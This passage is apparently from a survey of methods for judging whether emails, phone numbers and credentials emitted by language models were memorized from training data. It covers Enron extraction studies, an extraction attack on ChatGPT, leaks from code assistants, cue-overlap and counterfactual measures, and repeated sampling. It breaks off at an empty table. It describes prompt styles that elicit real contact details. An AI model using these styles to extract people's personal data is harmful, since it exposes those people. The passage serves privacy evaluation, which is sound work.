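*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends infini-gram to trace whole answers. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The data for the 32-billion-parameter model contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data and keeps those with the least common wording. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance. Tracing an answer of average length, 458 tokens, takes about 4.5 seconds.

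OLMoTrace was designed for prose, and two of its rules can hide an identifier. A matched stretch of text can't continue past a period, so the tool may split an email address, or a phone number with dots in it, into fragments. It also keeps only one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, which comes to 23 stretches for an average answer, and a number made of common digits may not be among them. An evaluator checking a particular number should therefore query the index directly. Liu and colleagues caution against treating a retrieved document as the cause of the output.

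All of these indexes find only exact copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. The tool did well on windows of seven tokens, but on windows of more than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each renamed variable broke the match and the remaining fragments occurred in many documents. A phone number recalled with one wrong digit is hard to trace for the same reason. The evaluator can search for the first seven digits, but up to a thousand numbers share them.

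### Emails and phone numbers from seven open models

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, carried out this kind of lookup on seven models with between 70 million and 6 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection that includes emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers' ground truth was the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original Enron corpus and the Pile's version of it. They checked both versions because the Pile's processing had removed some of the original text.

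The researchers prompted each of seven models in three styles. Targeted prompts were sentences that lead up to contact details, such as a request to send an email for more support. The second style was an email header with the sender, recipient and subject lines left empty, and the third was the first twelve words of a real training email. Each run used 5,000 prompts in one style, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds (the starting values for sampling), for a total of 63 runs and 315,000 outputs.

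With the targeted prompts, GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 distinct email-like strings per run, of which 27 were *verified* (found in the ground truth). It also wrote 939 phone-like strings, of which 15 were verified. In both cases, counting every well-formed string would have given a total about 60 times as high as counting only verified ones. An earlier study with the same model and prompts had reported 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers from 5,000 prompts without distinguishing verified strings from well-formed ones.

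The table shows the average number of verified values per run.

| Model | Emails: targeted | Emails: blank header | Emails: real opening | Phones: targeted | Phones: blank header | Phones: real opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M | 0 | 6 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 3 | 88 | 75 | 7 | 45 | 35 |
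| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 27 | 172 | 163 | 15 | 58 | 58 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 18 | 263 | 184 | 22 | 90 | 74 |
| GPT-J-6B | 114 | 374 | 413 | 59 | 76 | 180 |

With only three seeds, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for GPT-Neo-1.3B's 15 phone numbers runs from 5 to 25. The effect of model size is much larger than this uncertainty. The four Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, and the number of verified emails from a blank header rose from 6 with the 160-million-parameter model to 263 with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

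Larger models also wrote a higher proportion of verified addresses. With the blank header, 1 of Pythia-70M's 379 email-like strings was verified (0.3%), compared with 263 of 6,382 for Pythia-1.4B (4.1%) and 374 of 4,963 for GPT-J-6B (7.5%). The prompt mattered too. GPT-Neo-1.3B produced six times as many verified addresses from the blank header as from sentences that ask for an address. Makhlouf and colleagues think the header works because it resembles the start of the training emails. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a hit rate measured with one model or prompt applies to another.

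They also counted how often each ground-truth value occurs in the Pile and whether it turned up in any of the 63 runs.

| Occurrences in training data | Emails in data | Emails recovered | Rate | Phones in data | Phones recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% | 564 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% | 8,566 | 135 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% | 4,323 | 64 | 1.5% |
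| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% | 8,238 | 245 | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones 14–45) | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% | 4,146 | 264 | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones 46 or more) | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% | 1,425 | 375 | 26.3% |
| All | 86,689 | 1,843 | 2.1% | 27,262 | 1,091 | 4.0% |

An email address that occurred once had about a 1 in 600 chance of appearing anywhere in 315,000 outputs. One that occurred at least 50 times, perhaps because it was in a signature that every reply quoted, had about a 1 in 4 chance. Someone had posted the Israeli developer's number once, in 2015, so that post is a less likely source than a widely copied listing would be. The exact rates don't apply to Gemini, because larger models memorize more and a training set may contain several copies of one page.

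Even when a lookup confirms that an identifier is real, the model may not have memorized it. It may have built an email address from a name and Enron's usual pattern, or guessed the last four digits of a phone number after learning the area code and block code that a company's numbers share.

The repetition table allows a rough estimate of how many matches could be lucky guesses. Lucky guesses don't depend on how often a number appeared in the training data, so they could explain why the phone rate stays near 1.5% from one to five occurrences, but not why it rises to 26% as occurrences increase. If every match among numbers with one to five occurrences were lucky, and lucky matches occurred at the same rate among more frequent numbers, luck would account for about 420 of the 1,091 recovered phone numbers. Recall would be the obvious explanation for the remaining 670.

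Makhlouf and colleagues describe their verified counts as lower bounds, mainly because they checked only Enron values and so missed real addresses from other parts of the Pile. They also didn't count values with one wrong digit. More outputs would presumably have raised the counts too, since the largest average for a single run was 413 email addresses, while all the runs together recovered 1,843. The counts are therefore a minimum for how many training identifiers the models can emit, but not for how many they recall, since some verified values may be guesses or reconstructions.

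### Why ChatGPT's outputs matched far more often

Nasr and colleagues found a much higher share in 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They used an extraction attack and examined 15,000 of its outputs for personal data. Because OpenAI had not published the model's training data, they searched for the apparent personal data in a nine-terabyte corpus they had merged from four public training sets. They found a match for 16.9% of all 15,000 outputs, and for 85.8% of those that seemed to contain personal data.

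The way the outputs were elicited probably explains much of the gap between 85.8% and the 2% for GPT-Neo-1.3B. The attack led ChatGPT to reproduce passages of web text, and a model that copies someone's email signature word for word also copies the real phone number in it. A sentence that asks the reader to email for support has many possible continuations, so the model can complete it with any address that looks right. In a baseline test without the attack, only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT wrote were part of a 50-token sequence from the reference corpus.

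The reference corpora also differ. Makhlouf and colleagues accepted matches only with one company's emails, whereas Nasr and colleagues accepted matches with anything in nine terabytes of text. A larger corpus contains more of the real identifiers a model might recall, but it also produces more chance matches. Nasr and colleagues also counted names, birthdays, web addresses and social media handles as personal data. A common name will match some document in a corpus of that size whether or not the model recalled it from there.

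The two studies also count different things. Makhlouf and colleagues counted distinct values, so a frequently repeated address counted only once per run. The 85.8% is a share of outputs, and an output with several apparent identifiers has several chances to match. If each of three invented identifiers has a 5% chance of being in the corpus, at least one will match 14% of the time. Neither figure is a suitable starting probability that a phone number from an ordinary chat is recalled.

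Nasr and colleagues also measured how much the reference corpus missed. They split 494 outputs into 50-token pieces and searched for these on Google. They found 150 of the outputs on the web but only 70 in their corpus. If those 150 were all the memorized outputs in the sample, the corpus search missed 53% of them, and a failed search would only cut the odds that an output was memorized roughly in half. With a random 200 gigabytes of the nine-terabyte corpus, they would have found slightly less than a fifth as much memorized text.

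For passages, they counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from quotations, news articles written after the reference data shared no run longer than 25 tokens with it, so they doubled that length to be safe. A phone number is too short for a minimum length to guard against chance matches. But if a model writes a number in the middle of a longer text, the evaluator can search for the number together with the words around it. A document that contains the whole passage is much stronger evidence of recall than one that contains only the number.

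### What a developer can report

For its March 2025 technical report on the Gemma 3 models, Google checked whether memorized output contained personal data. It sampled documents from the training data, gave each model 50 tokens of a document and compared the next 50 tokens the model wrote with those in the original. It counted a continuation as memorized if it was identical to the original or differed by at most 10%. An automatic detector found no personal information in the memorized continuations of any Gemma 3 model, even though it flags many harmless strings.

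The result is more informative about passages than about identifiers. If a model recalls someone's phone number but puts it in a new sentence, the continuation doesn't count as memorized and the detector never processes it. The sample may also contain few documents with personal contact details. A more useful report for identifiers would count the distinct phone numbers and email addresses the model wrote in response to ordinary questions, how many of them appeared in the training data, and how many random numbers with the same prefixes also appeared in that data.

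### Registries and the web as substitutes

Outsiders checking identifiers from a commercial model can use only registries and public search, and most registries are closed to them. Public tables show which carrier holds a block of US phone numbers, for example, but not which numbers in the block have subscribers. Only the company that issued an access key can say whether the key exists. Banks' routing numbers are an exception, since they are listed in public directories.

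A registry match shows that someone holds the identifier today, but it may not show who held it when the training document was written. In the Spanish engineer's case, that earlier holder is the open question.

Anyone can search the web, and a web search often finds more than a search of a fixed corpus. A web match for a 50-token passage is strong evidence that the text was somewhere in the model's training data, because accidental matches of that length practically don't occur. Finding a bare phone number online doesn't show that it was in the training data, because the page may be newer than the model, the developer's crawler may never have visited it, or its owner may have copied the number from a chatbot. Developers also filter and deduplicate what they collect. Although the full Enron corpus was public, some of its text didn't reach the models that Makhlouf and colleagues tested.

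An evaluator can rule out some of these explanations by finding a copy of the page that a public web archive saved before the model's training ended. The copy shows that the page was available in time for training, but not that the developer used it. If a search finds nothing, the string may be invented, or its source may have disappeared since training. Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) point out in *CodexLeaks* that there is no feasible way to tell these cases apart without the training data.

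### Credentials and personal data from code assistants

Programmers sometimes leave passwords, access keys and personal data in their code, and much of that code is on GitHub. Researchers who study code models therefore use GitHub's search as a stand-in for the training data. Niu and colleagues did this with Codex, the OpenAI model behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They filtered the outputs, searched GitHub for the remaining strings and reviewed the matches by hand. About 8% of their prompts (43) led to confirmed leaks. When prompted about one person, the model often gave details of someone closely connected with that person in the training data. Searching for the string alone would have confirmed that such a detail was real without revealing that it belonged to someone else.

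*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) searched 8,127 Copilot suggestions for credentials and extracted 2,702 plausible secrets, after removing strings with the wrong format, too little randomness, obvious patterns or ordinary words. These filters remove crude placeholders, but an invented key with the right prefix and enough varied characters passes them all. The total is comparable to the 1,632 email-like strings in the Enron study, since both were counted before any check of the strings' origin.

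*Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many candidates were left after each step of checking. The researchers tested three GPT models and two DeepSeek models with 6,000 requests each. They used a language model to remove implausible values, then searched GitHub for the rest. They kept strings with 1 to 100 hits, because a string in hundreds of files is less likely to be someone's private data. Two of the researchers read the surrounding code to exclude documentation, test data and fictitious examples. The table gives averages for the GPT models.

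| Type of data | Requests answered | Plausible values | 1–100 hits on GitHub | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street address | 174 | 118 | 76.3 | 7 |
| Name | 322 | 156.7 | 61 | 8.7 |
| Email address | 198.3 | 152.3 | 20 | 15.3 |
| Phone number | 176 | 126 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| Identity number | 309 | 96.7 | 12 | 2 |
| Payment card | 83.7 | 55.3 | 6.7 | 2 |
| Secret key | 360.7 | 181.3 | 9.7 | 8 |
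| All 15 types in the study | 3,642 | 1,488.7 | 301.7 | 105.7 |

Overall, a fifth of the plausible values were on GitHub, and the reviewers confirmed about a third of those. The two DeepSeek models averaged 4,146 answered requests and 79.5 confirmed values.

The reliability of a GitHub match depended on the type of data. The reviewers confirmed about 80% of the secret keys and email addresses that had matches, about half of the phone numbers, and only 9% of the street addresses. Common street names appear in many unrelated files, whereas a long random key is very unlikely to appear twice by accident. Without the human review, names and street addresses would have made up almost half of the apparent leaks.

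Ge and colleagues call their counts a conservative lower bound because programmers may have changed or deleted files since training. They say they can't reliably estimate how many of the unconfirmed strings the models had memorized. Their limit of 100 hits adds to the undercount if a real person's email address is in many files. On the other hand, the reviewers could only judge whether a value was real personal data on GitHub, not whether the model had recalled it.

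### Checking without contacting holders or using live keys

Calling a number to check it would add to the unwanted calls that made these cases a problem. Trying a password or an access key on a live service is worse, because it means using someone else's account, with possible costs for the owner and legal consequences for the evaluator. Niu and colleagues did not try to log in with any credential they found. *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* tested only sandbox keys, which work in a trial environment where no real money moves. Two of these keys were valid, but both turned out to be examples from the documentation of the payment company Stripe, so even a working key isn't proof of a leak.

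Evaluators can answer most questions in a safer way. They can check whether a phone number belongs to the business the model named by comparing it with the number on the business's website. They can check whether an access key is real by sending it to the issuing company through its security reporting channel. The company can search its records without anyone using the key to log in, tell the evaluator whether it ever issued the key, and cancel it if necessary.

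Searching can also expose people. Typing an identity number into a search engine sends it to another company, which may store the query. Searching a downloaded corpus is safer, as is giving the list to the developer, who can run the search internally and return only the counts. Evaluators sometimes replace identifiers with hashes, scrambled codes that can't be reversed directly, before sharing a list. This protects long random keys but not short numbers, because anyone with the list could hash every valid Social Security number within minutes and see which hashes match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret shared by the two parties, prevents this as long as no one else learns the secret.

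Ge and colleagues masked the personal details in their published examples and withheld the raw strings. Niu and colleagues also masked the personal details in their examples. An evaluator can take the same precautions and still let others judge the result by publishing the number of distinct candidates of each type, what they searched and when, how many candidates matched, and how many matches remained after someone read the surrounding text.

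## Ruling out reconstruction from the prompt

Looking up an identifier in the training data can't show whether the model recalled it or reconstructed it from the prompt. Suppose an evaluator asks for the work email of Mara Lindqvist at the Norvale Museum (both invented for this example), and the model answers mara.lindqvist@norvale.example. Even if the training data contains that address, the model could have built it from the two names. A model can also reconstruct a phone number when the prompt contains a related one. If a web page lists an office's fax as (202) 555-0143 and its phone as (202) 555-0142, a model given the fax number can copy the first nine digits and guess the last.

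An evaluator can restrict the test to identifiers that are hard to guess from the prompt, which requires only the model's answers and a list of training records. The evaluator could instead compare the model with one trained without the record, but that takes more resources.

### Cue overlap

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of memorization by the type of prompt that elicits the identifier. In *verbatim* memorization, the model is given a passage from its training data and continues it with the exact identifier that followed. In *associative* memorization, the model produces the identifier when the prompt gives the owner's name or another detail about them. In *extractable* memorization, it produces the identifier in response to a generic request, such as one to list some phone numbers.

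Verbatim and associative prompts can contain part of the answer. Luo and colleagues measure how much with *cue overlap*, the fraction of the target that someone could read off the prompt:

*c*(*s*, *p*) = LCS(*s*, *p*) / |*s*|

Here *s* is the target, |*s*| is its length, *p* is the prompt, and LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that *s* and *p* share. Before comparing them, the researchers convert both to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation. For phone numbers they keep only the digits. For email addresses they drop the ending, such as .com, calculate the overlap separately for the part before the @ and for the domain, and average the two, weighted by the length of each part.

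The prompt "The email of Mara Lindqvist is" contains all 13 letters of "maralindqvist". The domain "norvale" has seven letters, and the longest run of them in the prompt is "al", which happens to occur where "Mara" meets "Lindqvist". The overlap is (13 + 2) / 20, or 0.75. The table also includes a less guessable address and two versions of the phone example.

| Prompt | Target | Shared characters | Cue overlap |
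|---|---|---|---|
| The email of Mara Lindqvist is | mara.lindqvist@norvale.example | 13 of 13 and 2 of 7 | 0.75 |
| The email of Mara Lindqvist is | kestrel47@norvale.example | 2 of 9 and 2 of 7 | 0.25 |
| Fax (202) 555-0143, phone | (202) 555-0142 | 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| Our area code is 202. Phone: | (202) 555-0142 | 3 of 10 | 0.3 |

The evaluator then chooses a threshold τ and calculates the hit rate only for targets below it:

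HR(τ) = correct answers with overlap below τ / all targets with overlap below τ.

With a threshold of 0.5, only the second and fourth rows would count. A correct answer in those rows is much harder to explain as a guess.

Overlap is a crude way to separate guessed addresses from memorized ones. An address made of someone's initials or nickname can have low overlap and still be easy to guess. A model may well have memorized Mara Lindqvist's address even though it could also have built it from her name, so excluding a correct answer with high overlap doesn't show that the model guessed it.

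### Most hits depend on cues

Luo and colleagues tested three mGPT models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. They collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from mC4, the public web corpus used to train the models. In the verbatim test, each model received the 100 tokens that preceded an identifier in the corpus and generated its most likely continuation. The 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

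The average cue overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses the model reproduced and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate was close to zero. Many of the phone numbers it reproduced followed a fax number or an extension that differed by a digit or two, and half of them (59) came from French pages, where such near-duplicates were common.

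The paper's breakdown by language contains a few exceptions to its statement that phone hits occurred only at high overlap. The largest model reproduced an English number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model reproduced a Lithuanian number that shared no digits with the prompt. With so many digits missing from the prompt, lucky guesses are very unlikely, so these numbers are the best candidates for real recall in the verbatim phone test.

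The prompts in the associative test gave a person's name, sometimes with their phone number or email address, and asked for the missing detail. The largest model got 172 email addresses and 12 phone numbers right over six prompt wordings. For every correct phone number, the person was in the Russian data and had an email address containing its digits, which the model could copy. Across the three models, 381 of the 477 correct email addresses (80%) were Gmail addresses, and the part before the @ nearly always matched the person's name, so guessing the name followed by @gmail.com will sometimes be right in any language.

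Two further results suggest that the models were guessing. When the researchers asked the questions in English instead of the language of the record, the largest model's Gmail hits rose from 143 to 273, while its hits at other providers rose only from 29 to 34. Luo and colleagues suspect that "mail" in the English prompt pushed the model toward Gmail. Also, only three of the addresses that this model produced from a name were among the 527 it had reproduced from the original text. We would expect more overlap if the model had firmly memorized the addresses.

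The most convincing evidence comes from 16,826 records with email addresses that were not in the training data. At any level of overlap, the model reproduced these held-out addresses about as often as the training addresses. It can't have recalled addresses it wasn't trained on, so guessing alone is enough to produce the hit rate at high overlap. But this comparison is between whole groups, so the training hits could include a few recalled addresses without visibly changing the rate.

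### Phone numbers generated without cues

To test extractable memorization, Luo and colleagues asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone. The phone prompts included only a country code, such as +1. Each model wrote 20,000 continuations for each language and type of identifier. Of the phone numbers generated, 0.28% (2,074) from the largest model and 0.23% (2,015) from the 1.3-billion-parameter model matched the corpus. For email addresses, the rates were 0.29% for the largest model and 0.34% for the smaller one.

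The published figures don't show whether 0.28% exceeds chance, because the paper doesn't give the number of distinct phone numbers searched. Danish numbers have eight digits, so random digits would match 0.28% of the time if the corpus contained 280,000 distinct Danish numbers. For US numbers, the same rate would require about 18 million, or fewer if the model favored area codes and blocks that often appear online.

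A second search with random endings would test whether the matches arose by chance. The percentage implies that the largest model generated about 740,000 phone numbers. If about 2,000 of the altered numbers matched, chance would explain the result. If only 200 did, most of the original matches would need another explanation, such as recall or a preference for popular endings. Luo and colleagues call this kind of leakage negligible, which is reasonable for the risk that a request will reveal a particular person's number, but the model could still have recalled some of the 2,074 numbers.

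### Why blank email headers gave hundreds of addresses

Luo and colleagues conclude that prompt cues explain most reported leaks and that genuine recall is rare. The blank-header experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues seems to contradict this, since GPT-J-6B wrote an average of 374 real Enron addresses per run after a prompt that contained no names. Part of the conflict disappears when the count is expressed as a rate, because 374 is only 0.4% of the 86,689 addresses the researchers were looking for. When Luo and colleagues repeated their verbatim test with GPT-J-6B and the Enron emails, they got 333 hits, or 0.95% of the addresses tested. Both results mean that the model is unlikely to output a randomly chosen person's address.

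Even with a blank header, a model can reconstruct an address by first writing an employee's name and then building the address from it. In that case it has recalled only the name. To detect this, an evaluator should calculate cue overlap against all the text before the address, including the model's own output.

Repetition probably explains much of the remaining difference. Addresses that occurred at least 14 times in the training data made up 20% of those in the Enron study but 83% of those recovered. Given a blank header, the model can write whichever addresses it has learned best, whereas Luo and colleagues asked about each record in their sample, however rare. The corpora also differ, since many people in a web corpus may appear on only one or two pages.

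Model size can't explain the difference, because GPT-J-6B has less than half as many parameters as the largest mGPT model. The model family might matter, but Makhlouf and colleagues found no consistent effect when they compared two pairs of similarly sized models from different families. All of those models were trained on the Pile, so the comparison can't be used to measure the effect of the corpus. To separate the effects of model family and corpus, someone would have to train one model family on both corpora and use the same prompts.

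Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tried to remove guessable addresses from the test. They discarded every Enron address that matched one of six common patterns, such as first.last or an initial followed by the surname, and sampled 200 of the rest. As a control, they made up 100 employees whose addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number. They gave the models several attempts at each address.

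| Model | Real addresses recovered (of 200) | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 31 | 74 |

The extra training used about a thousand factual questions and contained no email addresses, so the models can't have learned the additional addresses from it. Some of the addresses must already have been in the weights, in a form the first test didn't elicit. The models produced none of the invented employees' addresses.

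These results make it hard to argue that recall is negligible in large models, at least for a corpus as widely copied as Enron's. The control is limited, though, because the six patterns don't exclude every real address a model could guess. A model is unlikely to guess a name fragment followed by two arbitrary digits, but it might guess an address that uses "bob" for Robert. A better control would give the invented employees the same kinds of irregular addresses as the real ones. The three models also come from different families or generations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

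### Comparing with models that never saw the record

Filtering by overlap or by pattern only removes the guesses that an evaluator has thought of. A model trained without the record shows how often the answer comes out anyway, whatever the route. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. For a training document *x*,

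mem(*x*) = average of *M* over models trained with *x* − average of *M* over models trained without *x*,

where *M* is a model's performance on *x*. They used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees the preceding text.

Training two sets of models for every document would be impractical, so the researchers trained 400 models for each of three datasets, each model on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not, so the researchers could use the same 400 models to score every document in the dataset.

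A news item in capital letters scored 0.65, so models trained on it were 65 percentage points more accurate at predicting its tokens than models that weren't. Two automatically generated reports about stock options scored about 0.04. Models that hadn't seen one of these reports had seen others with nearly the same wording, so they predicted it almost as well.

For an identifier, the evaluator should calculate *M* only over the identifier's own tokens, because a page with one phone number consists mostly of other words. If models trained on Mara Lindqvist's address predict 95% of its tokens and models not trained on it predict 90%, the score is only 0.05, although both groups do well. If the figures for a random account number are 80% and 10%, the score is 0.70. All documents with the same identifier have to count as one unit, or a widely listed helpline would score near zero.

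*TRAP* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute, in which a developer randomly splits the data in half and trains one model on each half. For any record, the difference between the model trained on it and the other model is an unbiased estimate of the record's effect, provided that both models were trained in the same way. But the estimate is noisy, partly because the two models also differ in all their other training records. An average over a thousand phone numbers could be informative, but a claim about one person's number would need many more models.

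### The Hubble models

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to larger models. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. In each pair, the standard model trained only on the web text, while the perturbed model also trained on inserted passages, including biographies of fictional people. Each templated biography gave a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and UUID, a long random code. The researchers randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All insertions, including book passages and test questions, replaced only 0.08% of the smaller training set.

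When the prompt contained all of the biography up to the missing detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right nearly every time for biographies it had seen 16 times. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. The models produced email addresses with high accuracy under every prompt. They could complete a UUID after the full biography, but after the name alone they continued with a generic statement. A UUID is practically impossible to guess, so the models had clearly memorized codes that a name-only test would have missed.

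The standard models could often infer a fictional person's nationality from the name alone, so a correct nationality from a perturbed model is weak evidence of recall, even if the biography appeared 256 times in its training data. Comparing the two models' likelihoods can also mislead, because the perturbed model learned the template and gave a higher likelihood even to biographies it was not trained on. To isolate the effect of one record, an evaluator should compare, within the same model, biographies that were in its training data with those that were not, which is a fair comparison because the biographies were assigned at random.

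Memorization depended on more than the number of copies. The same number had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. In separate 1-billion-parameter models, biographies that appeared only in the first quarter of training were no longer memorized by the end, while those that appeared only in the last quarter were easier to extract than biographies spread over the whole run. A repetition count from a lookup is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model could have recalled an identifier.

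Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens took about 7,600 A100 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 200,000. At 7,600 GPU-hours per model, repeating the 400-model design with models of this size would take about three million. Commercial models are larger and are trained on many times more text.

*LACUNA* (2026) avoids much of this cost by continuing the training of existing models. It adds 1,200 synthetic personal profiles, and after training the researchers keep only those that the model has memorized. The training mixture contains 1.4 billion tokens of personal data, 2 billion tokens of questions and answers based on the profiles, and 4.3 billion tokens from an ordinary training corpus. Because the source of the resulting identifiers is known, they are useful for checking a detection method. But the profiles are repeated so much that the results can't be used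 to estimate how often a model would memorize a phone number from a web page.

### Removing one record changes what else comes out

Retraining without a record can also affect other people's identifiers. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) showed that removing the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack made other, previously safe examples vulnerable to the same attack.

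Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect with email addresses. They inserted Enron addresses into encyclopedia text, once each, and trained GPT-2-XL further on the result. They collected the addresses the model wrote in response to 25,000 prompts, deleted those addresses from the data and trained again from the same starting point. The new model wrote addresses the first one hadn't. After four rounds of deletion, no more appeared with those prompts.

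Random variation between training runs could also produce new addresses, so the researchers trained five models on the unchanged data as controls. In all five trials, the models trained after a deletion revealed more distinct addresses than the controls did. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. The newly exposed addresses had a relatively high likelihood under the original model, which suggests that it had been close to generating them.

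The number of addresses the researchers could extract by sampling also rose, from 57 to 283, when they doubled the number of addresses in the training data. Some of the newly extracted addresses had been in the data before the doubling. In another experiment, the model produced 177 addresses only some time after it was trained on them. When the researchers removed the intervening text that contained the names in those addresses and trained again, the model produced only 10 of them.

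This last result is also compatible with reconstruction. Borkar and colleagues counted any emitted address that was in the training data, but text that repeats a person's name could help a model either recall their address or build it. To tell which happened, they would have had to remove the address from the training data and keep the text containing the name.

Because of these side effects, an address that appears only after retraining may come from a record that was in both training sets. An evaluator with a single pair of models should therefore score the removed identifier itself rather than count all the identifiers each model emits. That score still depends on which other records are in the training data, so Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues averaged over many random subsets of the data.

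## Repeated sampling, model confidence and internal signals

An evaluator who can't retrain a model with a given record left out can still ask the same question hundreds of times, look at the probability of each digit and, with access to the weights, examine the model's internal computation. These methods all measure how strongly the model favors the number, but that tendency can have several causes.

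### Concentrated and spread-out probability

Suppose a model gives the phone number of the fictional Norvale Museum as (202) 555-0142. The number is in the range reserved for fiction, but this example treats it as ordinary. If the model memorized the number, it will usually give each part a high probability. If it learned only which area code and block are common in the city, the probability will drop at the last four digits. The table shows made-up values for both cases.

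| Part of the number | Recalled | Ending invented |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 555 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Whole number | 0.85 | 0.00006 |

An evaluator who can see only the models' text output can detect the same difference by sampling repeatedly. In 100 separate conversations, the first model would give this number about 85 times, while the second would usually give 100 different numbers.

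*Entropy* summarizes the spread in one figure. If *f* is the share of answers that contain a particular number, the entropy is the sum of −*f* × log₂ *f* over all the numbers in the answers. It is 0 bits if every answer is the same. In the example, it is about 1.2 bits for the first model (if the other 15 answers all differ) and 6.6 bits for the second, the maximum for 100 answers. The evaluator should sample at temperature 1 without a top-p cutoff, because a lower temperature or a cutoff makes any model look more certain.

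Repeated sampling can also return the same invented value many times. Irregular, for example, got the same password in 18 of 50 conversations, and a model might often produce phone numbers ending in 1234. The most common answer can also be a placeholder, such as the 4242 test card, or a memorized number that belongs to a different business.

A model's answers can also vary when it is recalling memorized numbers. If the museum has separate phone lines for tickets, tours and the press, the model may divide its probability among them. A number from a single web page might have a probability of 1%, which is far above chance but easy to miss in ten answers.

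### How many samples are enough

Let *q* be the probability that one answer contains the number. The probability that *n* independent answers all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, this is about 95%. If none of 300 answers contains the number, *q* is probably below 1%. It could easily be 0.1%, since the number would then appear at least once in 300 answers only 26% of the time.

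Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turn this formula into a definition of memorization. They give a model the beginning of a training text and call the text (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* tries produce the exact continuation at least once with a probability of *p* or more. The number of tries needed is

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*).

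An evaluator who has token probabilities can compute *q* in one pass through the model instead of drawing samples. This is the product of the probabilities of the continuation's tokens, adjusted for the sampling settings.

Sampling can find text that greedy decoding misses. In one example from the paper, Pythia-12B ranked the correct token first for 36 steps and second at the 37th. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never returned to the original text. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens would reproduce the whole 50-token passage 16.2% of the time. Across 10,000 Enron passages, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia-2.8B, while enough sampling could extract 9%.

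More tries also produce more matches by chance. To measure this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails from a spam dataset that the model had not seen. With 500,000 tries and *p* set at 90%, 0.3% of the unseen passages were extractable, compared with 4.4% of the training passages.

That is a convincing control for 50-token passages but not for phone numbers. A model that gets the first six digits right and picks the last four uniformly at random has a one in 10,000 chance of producing any given number in the block, so 500,000 tries would almost certainly produce it. A control for phone numbers has to use phone numbers from similar texts that the model was not trained on.

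### Phone numbers from diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step, in any order. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three diffusion models, with 170 million, 629 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and a left-to-right model that matched the largest one in size and training data. They then trained these four models and LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model from another group, on the Enron emails for one pass.

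The test used 3,000 prompts for email addresses and 3,000 for phone numbers, each consisting of the 100 tokens before the identifier. The table shows how many identifiers the models had at least a 50% or 99% chance of producing within 10,000 tries. The diffusion models filled in one token at a time.

| Model | Emails, 50% | Emails, 99% | Phones, 50% | Phones, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
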